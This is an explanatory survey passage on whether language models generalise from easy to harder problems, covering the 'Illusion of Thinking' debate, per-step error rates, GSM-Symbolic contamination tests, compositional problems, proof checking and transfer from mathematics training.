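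Labels have helped in practice. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had already put a label before every digit in parity problems and had models copy the label of each 1 into their written steps. All the models trained on lengths up to 40 then solved problems of length 50 perfectly. Kraus and colleagues prompted three open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to use numbers as labels when evaluating logical formulas and tracking rearrangements. Accuracy generally improved, and by more on longer problems.

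### Better tests and larger models

Experimenters can't test every length, but they can choose problems that are more likely to expose a faulty rule. Some should be far longer than anything in training, and some should be unusual, such as strings of all 1s or sums with very long chains of carries. They should report accuracy separately for each length, and the length at which it drops sharply, because a single average depends on the mix of lengths. Even a perfect score on 500 random problems of one length shows only that the error rate on such problems is probably below about 0.6%.

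Adding long examples to the training data is a good way to make a model more reliable, but it also raises k, the cut-off between easy and hard problems. If the training data includes a few strings of length 100, success at that length does not count as easy-to-hard generalisation, even if all the other examples are shorter.

The theorems apply less directly to large language models. They describe networks trained on a single task by learners that fit all the data perfectly. Language models instead learn from mixed text, where the longest example of a given task is usually unknown. Many of them use rotary position codes, which represent the distance between two tokens. Kraus and colleagues expect their limit to hold for these codes too. Henry and colleagues doubt that the existing mathematical description matches how rotary codes work in practice.

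A real model also has a limit on how much text it can process, so nobody needs it to work at every length. Kraus and colleagues point out that a fixed supply of labels is enough for any such limit. For practical purposes, a guarantee for a certain number of steps would do. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove one of this kind:

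error on a T-step problem ≤ c × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)

Here ε₁ to ε_T are the average errors on steps 1 to T, and c depends on how many tokens the model writes per step but not on T. Halving the error on each step lets the same limit cover twice as many steps.

The guarantee assumes that the steps in a long problem resemble the steps in training, and the limit rises if they don't. Accuracy fell from turn to turn in Sinha and colleagues' running totals, so this assumption can't be taken for granted. An experimenter can check it for a particular model and length by taking single steps out of long problems and measuring how often the model gets them right.

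## Does failure on longer problems show that a model cannot reason?

A model that fails on long problems is unreliable at that length. Some researchers go further and argue that it was not reasoning on the short problems either. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A reasoner that has the procedure for a puzzle can apply it at any size.
2. The model fails at larger sizes.
3. So the model does not have the procedure.

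This conclusion applies to only one puzzle. To conclude that the model cannot reason, we must also assume that it solved the small cases without reasoning, such as by recalling similar examples from its training data, and that it does the same on other problems. The best-known dispute over the argument began in June 2025, when a group at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

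In that paper, Shojaee and colleagues gave models four puzzles and gradually increased the size of each. Two were the Tower of Hanoi and a version of Blocks World. In the third, checker jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers must swap places in a row with one empty space. They can only move forwards, by sliding or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. In the fourth, river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

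The main comparison paired reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the puzzle and the model, both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and began to fail at around eight, which take 255.

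The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, then unexpectedly became shorter near the point of collapse, although most were well below the token limit. This shortening was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles. They expected this to help, because following a method should take less work than finding one, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They concluded that the models were limited in carrying out logical steps as well as in planning them.

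### Which objections hold

The clearest fault was in the river-crossing puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. The original paper had scored models as failing these cases. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the cases with fewer than six pairs. They replied that most of the models' failures began at three pairs, where a solution takes just 11 moves.

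That reply is fair for the models they tested, but a replication weakens it as a general claim. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable cases, ten times each. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat, or with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It did worst with four and five pairs and a three-person boat.

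The 100-pair puzzle takes about 200 crossings, but it can be solved by repeating one routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. With five pairs and three seats, no such routine is available and very few sequences work. Gemini could therefore solve the long puzzle and still fail a much shorter one that required a search. Neither length nor the number of pairs predicted where it would fail.

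Lawsen's next objection was that the models reached their token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. The objection holds for 13 disks or more, and the revised paper drops those sizes. It can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,600 tokens. An earlier draft of Lawsen's comment estimated that models would reach the limit with far fewer disks, because it assumed that they write out the whole list again at every step, but readers pointed out that they don't.

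Lawsen also quotes a model that cut short its list of moves with a remark about not making the answer too long. If this were the usual reason for failure, the lists would be correct up to the point where they stop. But Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

They also tested whether the collapse came from randomness in how models choose each word. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks with this randomness and none without it, so randomness was not the main cause.

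A smaller complaint is that the original Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, which can be extremely hard to find, while the grader accepted any valid one. The prompt printed in the revised paper requires only a sequence of moves. It is unclear how much the original mismatch mattered.

The most relevant objection is about the form of the answer. Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable accuracy figure. A model that can write this program has the procedure in at least one sense, even if it can't carry out every step itself.

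Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are standard exercises and probably appear in the training data, so the models may have recalled the program rather than worked it out. They are right that this possibility makes the program weak evidence of reasoning, but even a recalled program counts against the claim that the models lacked the procedure.

### A sudden drop is not a sign of pattern matching

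In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) make the argument more precise. They propose that as problems grow, a model's accuracy should decline gradually if it carries out an algorithm and drop abruptly if it matches patterns. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found abrupt drops on most of the puzzles.

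The trouble is that a solver with the right algorithm and a small, constant error rate would also show an abrupt drop on some of these puzzles. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves. If every move must be right, the success rates would be:

| Disks | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 | 2,047 | 4,095 |
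| One error per 100 moves | 73% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| One error per 1,000 moves | 97% | 88% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

The success rate of the solver in the bottom row falls from 77% to 13% with three more disks, though the solver is no worse at any single move. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula for this puzzle and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, which weakens their own test.

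Their results do show that the point at which a model fails depends heavily on the puzzle. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro failed that level but solved all six levels of a logic task on which most of the other models failed from the third level. A model's limit on one puzzle is therefore a poor guide to its limit on another, and it is risky to draw conclusions about reasoning in general from a single puzzle.

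A constant error rate does not fit the 2025 results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves of the ten-disk tower but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are the same as the ten-disk solution, because the solver has to move the top ten disks before the eleventh. So the model failed on moves it got right in the smaller puzzle. This is better evidence for the sceptics than the collapse, since a solver that followed the procedure steadily would do equally well on the early moves of both puzzles.

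### Planning and execution

Sinha and colleagues argue that the dispute rests on a confusion between planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) and execution (carrying them out). In their view, the models in the Apple study had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but then failed in execution.

The running-total task required no planning, yet even models that were almost perfect on the first step soon made mistakes. This is a counterexample to the premise that a reasoner that has a procedure can apply it to problems of any size, unless "having the procedure" means being able to carry it out without error.

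Their horizon formula, which turns accuracy per step into the number of steps a model can complete, also works in reverse as a way to estimate error rates. For reasoning models, the researchers looked for the largest number of additions that each could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps completed | Error rate this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
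| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The error rates are rough because they assume that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. All four models would score above 99.8% on a test of single additions, even though one can handle 18 times as many steps as another. The only difference between a model that fails at 200 steps and one that succeeds may therefore be how often each makes a mistake on a single step.

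GPT-5's result is weaker evidence that it can handle long chains than it may appear. A sum can be added in any order and in separate groups, so 2,176 additions do not have to form a chain of 2,176 dependent steps. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

In models that did not reason before answering, some of the later mistakes came from seeing earlier ones. The largest of these models were almost perfect at turn 100 when given a fully correct record of earlier turns. Deleting the earlier turns also helped, but telling the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. The models' knowledge of the procedure was the same throughout, so the differences in these cases came from the text they were given.

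### Long procedures and recovery from mistakes

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested longer and more varied procedures in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. They gave 15 open models two numbers and a list of instructions such as "add the first two results" or "divide the fourth by the second". Average accuracy fell from 63% with five steps to 20% with 95 steps.

If every step carried the same risk of error, 63% accuracy at five steps would imply about 0.02% at 95 steps, but accuracy fell far more slowly here. One reason is that the average combines strong models with weak ones that fail at any length. Some failures also had little to do with individual steps. The share of outputs with any readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points, which could account for more than half of the drop in accuracy.

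The difficulty of the arithmetic also matters. Models scored about 35 points higher on procedures made up of addition and subtraction than on those made up of multiplication and division, where the numbers could become extremely large. Wrong answers on the multiplication and division procedures may reflect trouble with large numbers more than trouble following instructions. The study did not include any commercial frontier models.

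Panda and colleagues report that models almost never recovered from a wrong first answer, but their measure misses any corrections a reasoning model can make before it answers. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, a 2026 study of reasoning behaviours, examined attempts with at least one detected failure in the reasoning. On some tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models still reached the right answer in these attempts two to three times as often as ordinary models. But their rate on one set of visual puzzles was only 23%, and ordinary models recovered more often on a logic benchmark. In attempts with no detected failure, both kinds of model were right at least 96% of the time.

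Recovery from errors matters to the argument because two solvers may have the same procedure but differ in how often they catch their mistakes. A solver that catches most of them can complete a long task with a fairly high error rate, while one that never does needs near-perfect steps.

### One move at a time

If the models fail because they can't sustain a long run, breaking the run into separate moves should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length. Each call gave the model a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position.

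The system sampled answers to each step until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance that the right one wins by a margin of k votes is:

P(correct) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

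With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a margin of three, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about one in a billion. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error.

A script passed the position from one call to the next and the researchers supplied the strategy, so the model did not complete the million steps alone, and the result is not evidence about planning. The error rate on single moves before voting is more relevant here. It stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. Since the moves in a large tower were no harder for the models than those in a small one, the collapse in longer runs must come from something else, such as losing track of the position.

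Splitting the puzzle into smaller pieces was not enough by itself. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, and it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. The prompts were close to the Apple originals and did not include a strategy, which is a likely reason the result differed from that of Meyerson and colleagues. Without a strategy, a solver in the middle of a puzzle has to work out where the whole stack is going before it can choose a move. Meyerson and colleagues also used voting, which helped.

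Checker jumping shows a limit of the method. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) supplied the best strategy for the puzzle and asked for one move per call. Most moves were almost always right, but a few positions were consistently hard. With 12 or more checkers of each colour, OpenAI's o4-mini gave the wrong move more than half the time at some of these positions. Voting makes errors more likely in such cases. If a model is right 40% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of a correct decision to about 23%.

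Different models mostly struggled with different positions, so the difficulty does not seem to come from the puzzle itself. When a model's answers disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it write out the next eight moves instead of one, which got it past many of the hard positions. A bad move then often led to a visible contradiction a few moves later, which the model could correct. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, compared with 11 when it worked out each move in isolation.

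These errors are hard for both sides to explain. The model repeatedly makes the same mistake at the same position, even with the strategy in its context, so the errors aren't random and it hasn't fully mastered the procedure. But it also applies the strategy correctly at nearly every other position, which would be strange if it had no procedure at all.

The checker experiment also casts doubt on one of the Apple results. The algorithm that Shojaee and colleagues supplied for this puzzle tells the solver to try every possible move and go back after a dead end. Following it still involves a long search, so it's not surprising that supplying it didn't help. Their Tower of Hanoi algorithm does specify every move, so the lack of improvement on that puzzle is better evidence that models have trouble carrying out an algorithm.

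### People, paper and programs

People also make mistakes on long calculations. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by the school method takes 2,500 single-digit products, besides the carrying and adding. Someone who got one product in 1,000 wrong, on average, would get all 2,500 right only about 8% of the time. We would suggest that this person check the work rather than conclude that they can't multiply.

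The comparison with people has limits. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested got worse at a task as they repeated it. The researchers remark that people usually get better with repetition, though they did not test this. A person who can do the first 100 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi would also be unlikely to fail the same moves because two more disks lay underneath. If people are the standard, occasional slips on long problems are no evidence that a model cannot reason, but this kind of inconsistency is some evidence that it does not reliably grasp the procedure.

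A fair comparison also needs similar conditions. Someone solving a wooden Tower of Hanoi can always see the position, while the models in the Apple study had to list their moves with no board to look at. They could write down the position as they went, as a person could on paper, but this made the chain of thought longer, with more chances for error.

Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models write programs to solve the problems. They compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the students understand. They also ask how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could be trusted to write complex code.

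The exam analogy works when the question is what the network can do by itself. It's a less convincing reason to discount programs altogether, because a correct program for any number of disks states the general procedure more clearly than a list of moves for eight disks. The question about complex code also assumes that writing a procedure requires the same reliability as executing it by hand, but a computer can run a short program to generate millions of moves without error.

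Whether to allow tools therefore depends on what the test is for. The Tower of Hanoi measures how long a model can keep track of its place in the solution if tools are not allowed, but it measures very little if they are, because the program that solves it is so well known. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools would be informative where the model has to devise a program because none is known. A test without tools would be artificial for an employer who wants a long job done correctly.

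### Long tasks and mathematics in late 2026

Recent models still have trouble with long tasks even when they have tools. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a model types commands into a computer and reads the output. It separates a task's work, the number of operations it needs, from its depth, the number of times the model must read a result before it can choose what to do next. A task with a thousand independent operations can have little depth, because one script can run them all.

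Most automatically generated tasks were shallow. Of the generated tasks that a model could solve, 94% took three turns or fewer when the researchers told models that they had only a few turns. The researchers then built 105 deeper tasks, each with several parts, in which the usual approach fails at least once in every part. Six current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each completed fewer than half of these tasks.

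Other tests from October 2026 had similar results. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the second-best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 32 of 77 long computer tasks. In the first 40 steps of its longer software-rebuilding runs, half of its commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models wrote code for three-dimensional scenes in which events unfold in stages. GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high with 13 stages as on short sequences, but its scores fell much less when it worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding software. Because changing the software made such a difference, limits on the model's reasoning can't be the only cause of the drop.

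Over the same period, models became extremely good at mathematics. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reports that by September they had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. He had predicted 32% by the end of the year. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the release in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

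In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) explains that the answer is a counterexample and that computer proof checkers have accepted a formal version of the proof.

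These results rule out the broad conclusion that some readers drew from the Apple paper. Language models still fail on many long tasks, but they can also prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a collapse at some length can't by itself show that a model is unable to reason. The results don't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a general method for river crossing in 2025, because they concern much stronger models, and a short proof that takes great ingenuity is a different kind of challenge from a list of a thousand easy moves.

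## What does success on harder problems show?

A model that solves problems harder than its examples has produced the right answers. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the model went beyond anything it had seen, that it used a sound method, or that it would do equally well at other kinds of work, though people often infer these things.

### Was the hard problem new to the model?

A model's pretraining text may contain the exact test question with its answer, the same question with different numbers, or another question that takes the same steps to solve. If it contains the exact question, the model can reproduce the answer from memory. Otherwise the model has to work out the answer, but it may still be following a solution it learned in pretraining.

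In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) rewrote questions from GSM8K to check whether models had memorised the answers. They turned 100 questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then generated 50 versions of each. The steps stay the same but the answers change, so a model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the new versions. Of the 25 models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, 22 scored lower, though GPT-4o lost only 0.1 percentage points. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing only the names.

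They also made some of the questions harder. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. An added clause cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the cost down to $24. A second added clause takes 25% off bills over $10, which brings the cost down further to $18. In a separate version of the test, the added clause looks relevant but doesn't change the answer.

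| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Relevant clauses made little difference to o1-preview, but irrelevant ones lowered every model's accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, o1-preview calculated a shopping bill at last year's prices because the question mentioned that they had been 10% lower.

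Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were trying to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. They also ran a small easy-to-hard experiment in which they fine-tuned Phi-3.5, a small model, on 10,000 questions with one added clause. The model then did slightly better on new questions of that kind and worse on questions with two added clauses.

### How much of the drop was real?

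The comparison between old and new questions uses only 100 original questions. A model with a true accuracy of 88% could easily score from 82% to 94% on a set of that size. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) allowed for this uncertainty and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a decline across the models taken together.

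They also questioned what Mirzadeh and colleagues had made of the spread in scores, which widened as the questions got harder. The original paper took this as a sign that pattern matching was becoming more difficult. But if a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, chance alone produces a spread (standard deviation) of:

√(p(1 − p) / N)

This is largest when p is 50%, so scores spread out more as accuracy falls towards that level. For GPT-4o, the formula gives 2.2 percentage points on the standard questions and 3.2 on those with two added clauses, and the actual figures were 1.9 and 3.4.

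Another problem was that the new questions often used larger numbers. In one template, a total that was 62 in the original question could be anything from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that this change alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing all the arithmetic correctly from 86.6% to 82.1%. Its score on the whole benchmark had fallen by a similar amount, 5.9 points.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Their own test treats each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, which makes a small drop look more certain than it is.

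Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the comparison on 20 of the open models with a method better suited to the data. Some questions are harder than others, and all versions of a question share much of its difficulty. A mixed model, a standard statistical tool for grouped data, takes this into account:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × V + u_q

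P is the chance of a correct answer, and a sets the overall level. V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, so b measures the effect of rewriting. The term u_q is higher for easier questions. The effect of rewriting was significant in eight of the 20 models, but in four of those eight it was no longer significant when the researchers also accounted for the size of the numbers.

The remaining effects probably had different causes. Phi-2 did about equally well on old and new questions when it wrote a short Python program for each one, which suggests its problem was arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from training.

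A non-significant result does not rule out contamination, especially with so few original questions. The re-analysis also leaves out the larger commercial models and the questions with added clauses. The drop on questions with irrelevant clauses is much better supported, since Ivanova and colleagues found it significant in every model. Its meaning is less clear, because school problems rarely include useless facts, so a model may have learned to use every number it sees. Ivanova and colleagues suggest testing whether it helps to warn models that some information may be irrelevant.

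A model that does equally well on old and new versions of a problem may still have practised the method many times, since changing the numbers can only expose a memorised answer. The best evidence that a model has gone beyond its training data comes from problems that nobody had solved, such as those behind the AI-written proofs of late 2026. The model could not have seen those proofs, though it had probably seen many of the techniques they use.

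### Familiar pieces in a new problem

A model can also get a new problem right by combining pieces it has seen before. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that the language models of the time solved multi-step problems this way. They studied multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. They drew each solution as a graph of small calculations, much like MathGAP's graphs of word problems.

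The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering nearly every problem up to a certain size, such as three digits by three. The model was very accurate at these sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger problems. Training on written steps made it almost perfect at the familiar sizes, yet it failed completely on larger problems. The researchers then spent about $90,000 on much longer training, in case a general method emerged late, but accuracy on larger problems did not improve.

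Some parts of an answer are easy to get right without doing the whole calculation. Dziri and colleagues measured this with relative information gain:

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about part of the answer, Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know part of the question, X. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so the ratio for that digit is 1. If the numbers end in 7 and 9, for example, the product ends in 3 however long they are. The first digit is also fairly predictable from the first digits of the two numbers. The models learned these shortcuts, which explains why some of their wrong answers began and ended with the correct digits.

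The researchers' main evidence for piece-by-piece matching came from the training data. Long multiplication of 27 × 49, for example, includes the whole calculation of 7 × 49. The smaller calculations within a test problem had usually appeared more often in the training data when the model got the problem right than when it got it wrong. This fits their explanation, but a model learning a general method would probably also do better on the steps it had seen most often in training.

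Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, point out that ordinary tests of this kind mix several possible sources of success. They defined pattern matching precisely and built tasks in which little else could help. Each task combines two lookup tables:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The first table turns the symbols x₁ and x₂ into an intermediate result, and the second combines that result with x₃ to give the answer, t. Suppose that in the training data, "A B" and "D E" give the same answer when followed by C. A learner might infer that the two pairs are interchangeable. If it has also seen that "A B F" gives G, it can then answer G for the unseen "D E F". Under this definition, pattern matching covers every problem a learner can solve by such substitutions.

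Chang and colleagues filled the tables at random and trained networks the size of GPT-2 from scratch. The networks did better on new combinations when the training data contained more evidence that two pairs were interchangeable. A single shared context was often not enough. They did no better than guessing on problems that substitution couldn't solve, but because the tables were random, there was no way to work out those answers. Arithmetic is different because its rules also apply to numbers the learner hasn't seen.

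These experiments show that a network can solve new combinations without a general method, but not that larger models always work this way. The failure on larger multiplications was also not permanent, since Lee and colleagues later extended a small transformer from five-digit to nine-digit multiplication by training it on its own answers.

### Two solved problems in a row

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that could solve ordinary school problems could also solve two in a row. Their test, Compositional GSM, links 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems. In one pair, a third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands and two thirds of those are female, which makes six. The second problem uses that answer as the volume of Peter's locker in cubic inches. Peter's locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half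 the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

If a model solves S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second ones separately, it should solve about S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. The table shows how far each model fell short of that:

| Model family | Larger or costlier model | Smaller or cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 points | 14.2 points (mini) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.8 points (Pro) | 11.3 points (Flash) |
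| Llama 3 | 4.9 points (70B) | 27.5 points (8B) |
| Gemma 2 | 18 points (27B) | 37.3 points (9B) |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 2.6 points (72B) | 21.9 points (7B) |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more than 80% of the competition problems in MATH, but less than 60% of these pairs of school problems. A model can therefore score well on harder mathematics without being able to reliably use the answer to one simple problem to solve another.

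Contamination does not seem to be the main reason. Most models did about as well on the second problems, which contained new numbers, as on the original GSM8K questions. Some models failed first problems that they could solve alone. The first problem in a pair doesn't depend on the second, so the extra text apparently distracted them. Others solved the first problem but made mistakes on the second.

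Training on GSM8K could widen the gap. When Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions, the model's scores on single problems and on pairs both rose at first. After 100 training steps, its score on single problems kept rising while its score on pairs fell, so testing only single problems would have missed the decline.

The shortfall was already small for the best models of 2024, and later work showed that training can reduce it. *h1* and *Composition-RL* improved performance on linked problems by rewarding models for solving them.

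### Checking the proof as well as the answer

Checking every step is one way to find out whether a model used a sound method. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) did this in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* with ProofGrid, 15 tasks in formal logic and equations. Models write, check or complete proofs in a simple notation, and a program verifies the result. The problems need no specialist knowledge and are short enough that running out of space is not a plausible explanation for failure.

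Models with similar scores on final answers could do very differently on proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91% on MATH-500 and GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, but on one proof-writing task they scored 94% and 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had reached 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, scored 6% on a harder proof-writing task, compared with 22% for o3. The AIME requires only a numerical answer, and competition mathematics is much more common in training data than the notation used in the proof task. o4-mini's AIME score was a poor guide to how well it could write a proof, though these results don't show that its competition answers came from bad reasoning.

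The program ignores minor slips in notation and finds the first real error in a proof. Using it, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that many models had a good overall plan but carried it out badly. Models also often wrote a faulty step that they rejected when shown it by itself, so they evidently could recognise the mistake but did not use that ability while writing the proof.

Most mathematical proofs are in ordinary language, which is harder to check by program, so researchers often use language models as graders. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect this to work, which is that checking a proof seems easier than finding one. Sun and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they trained a judge on easy problems to choose between solutions to harder ones.

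But a grader can miss some kinds of error. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* describes systems in which one copy of a model repeatedly revises a proof and another copy grades it. These systems can settle on a deeply flawed proof that the grader accepts almost entirely. Most changes would then lower the grade, so the first copy has little incentive to make them.

A marking scheme can make a weak grader less accurate. In one case from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a small model with a marking scheme gave a broken proof the full seven points in all 16 attempts, although the human mark was two. The scheme led the model to judge each item separately and miss that an error in one part undermined the others. Without the scheme, small models had to look at the proof more closely and did better. Larger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, took the error into account when marking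 the later items.

Formal proofs avoid this difficulty, as long as the formal statement matches the original question. Once a program such as Lean has verified a proof, we don't need to trust the model's judgement or the grader's. But a valid proof shows little about how the model found it, or how often it would find others.

### From mathematics to other kinds of problem

Success in mathematics might come from skills that apply widely or from specialised knowledge. In *General365*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two with 365 original puzzles and 1,095 variants that need only school-level knowledge. In one puzzle, five strangers stand in order of age, and 15 clues describe their ages, clothes, shoes and home regions. The solver has to find every possible age for one of the strangers and multiply those ages together.

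Gemini 3 Pro did best of the 26 models, solving 62.8% of the puzzles. Models had particular trouble with puzzles that contain misleading information or rules that defy common sense, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.7%, and with those that ask for the best strategy and not just a valid one, where it scored 50.8%.

Liu and colleagues contrast these results with near-perfect scores on mathematics and physics benchmarks, and conclude that models' reasoning depends heavily on the subject. The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the researchers removed puzzles that leading models solved easily. A set of mathematics problems selected in the same way would also produce low scores. The scores are also out of date, because the models are from 2025 and early 2026.

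The results are some evidence that reasoning skills carry over. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 54.9% of the puzzles, while the ordinary chat version solved 37.6%. But these puzzles have definite answers, which is an important similarity to mathematics.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions by a stronger model. The solutions included false starts, checks and changes of approach. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same problems with only the final tidy solution, or on long solutions to the number game Countdown. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, starting from a version that had only been pretrained:

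| Test | Before training | Mathematics, tidy solutions | Mathematics, long solutions | Countdown, long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 82.4% | 95.1% | 91.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 17.0% | 66.0% | 41.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 40.3% | 55.1% | 43.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1% | 48.3% | 63.3% | 53.0% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 71.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% |

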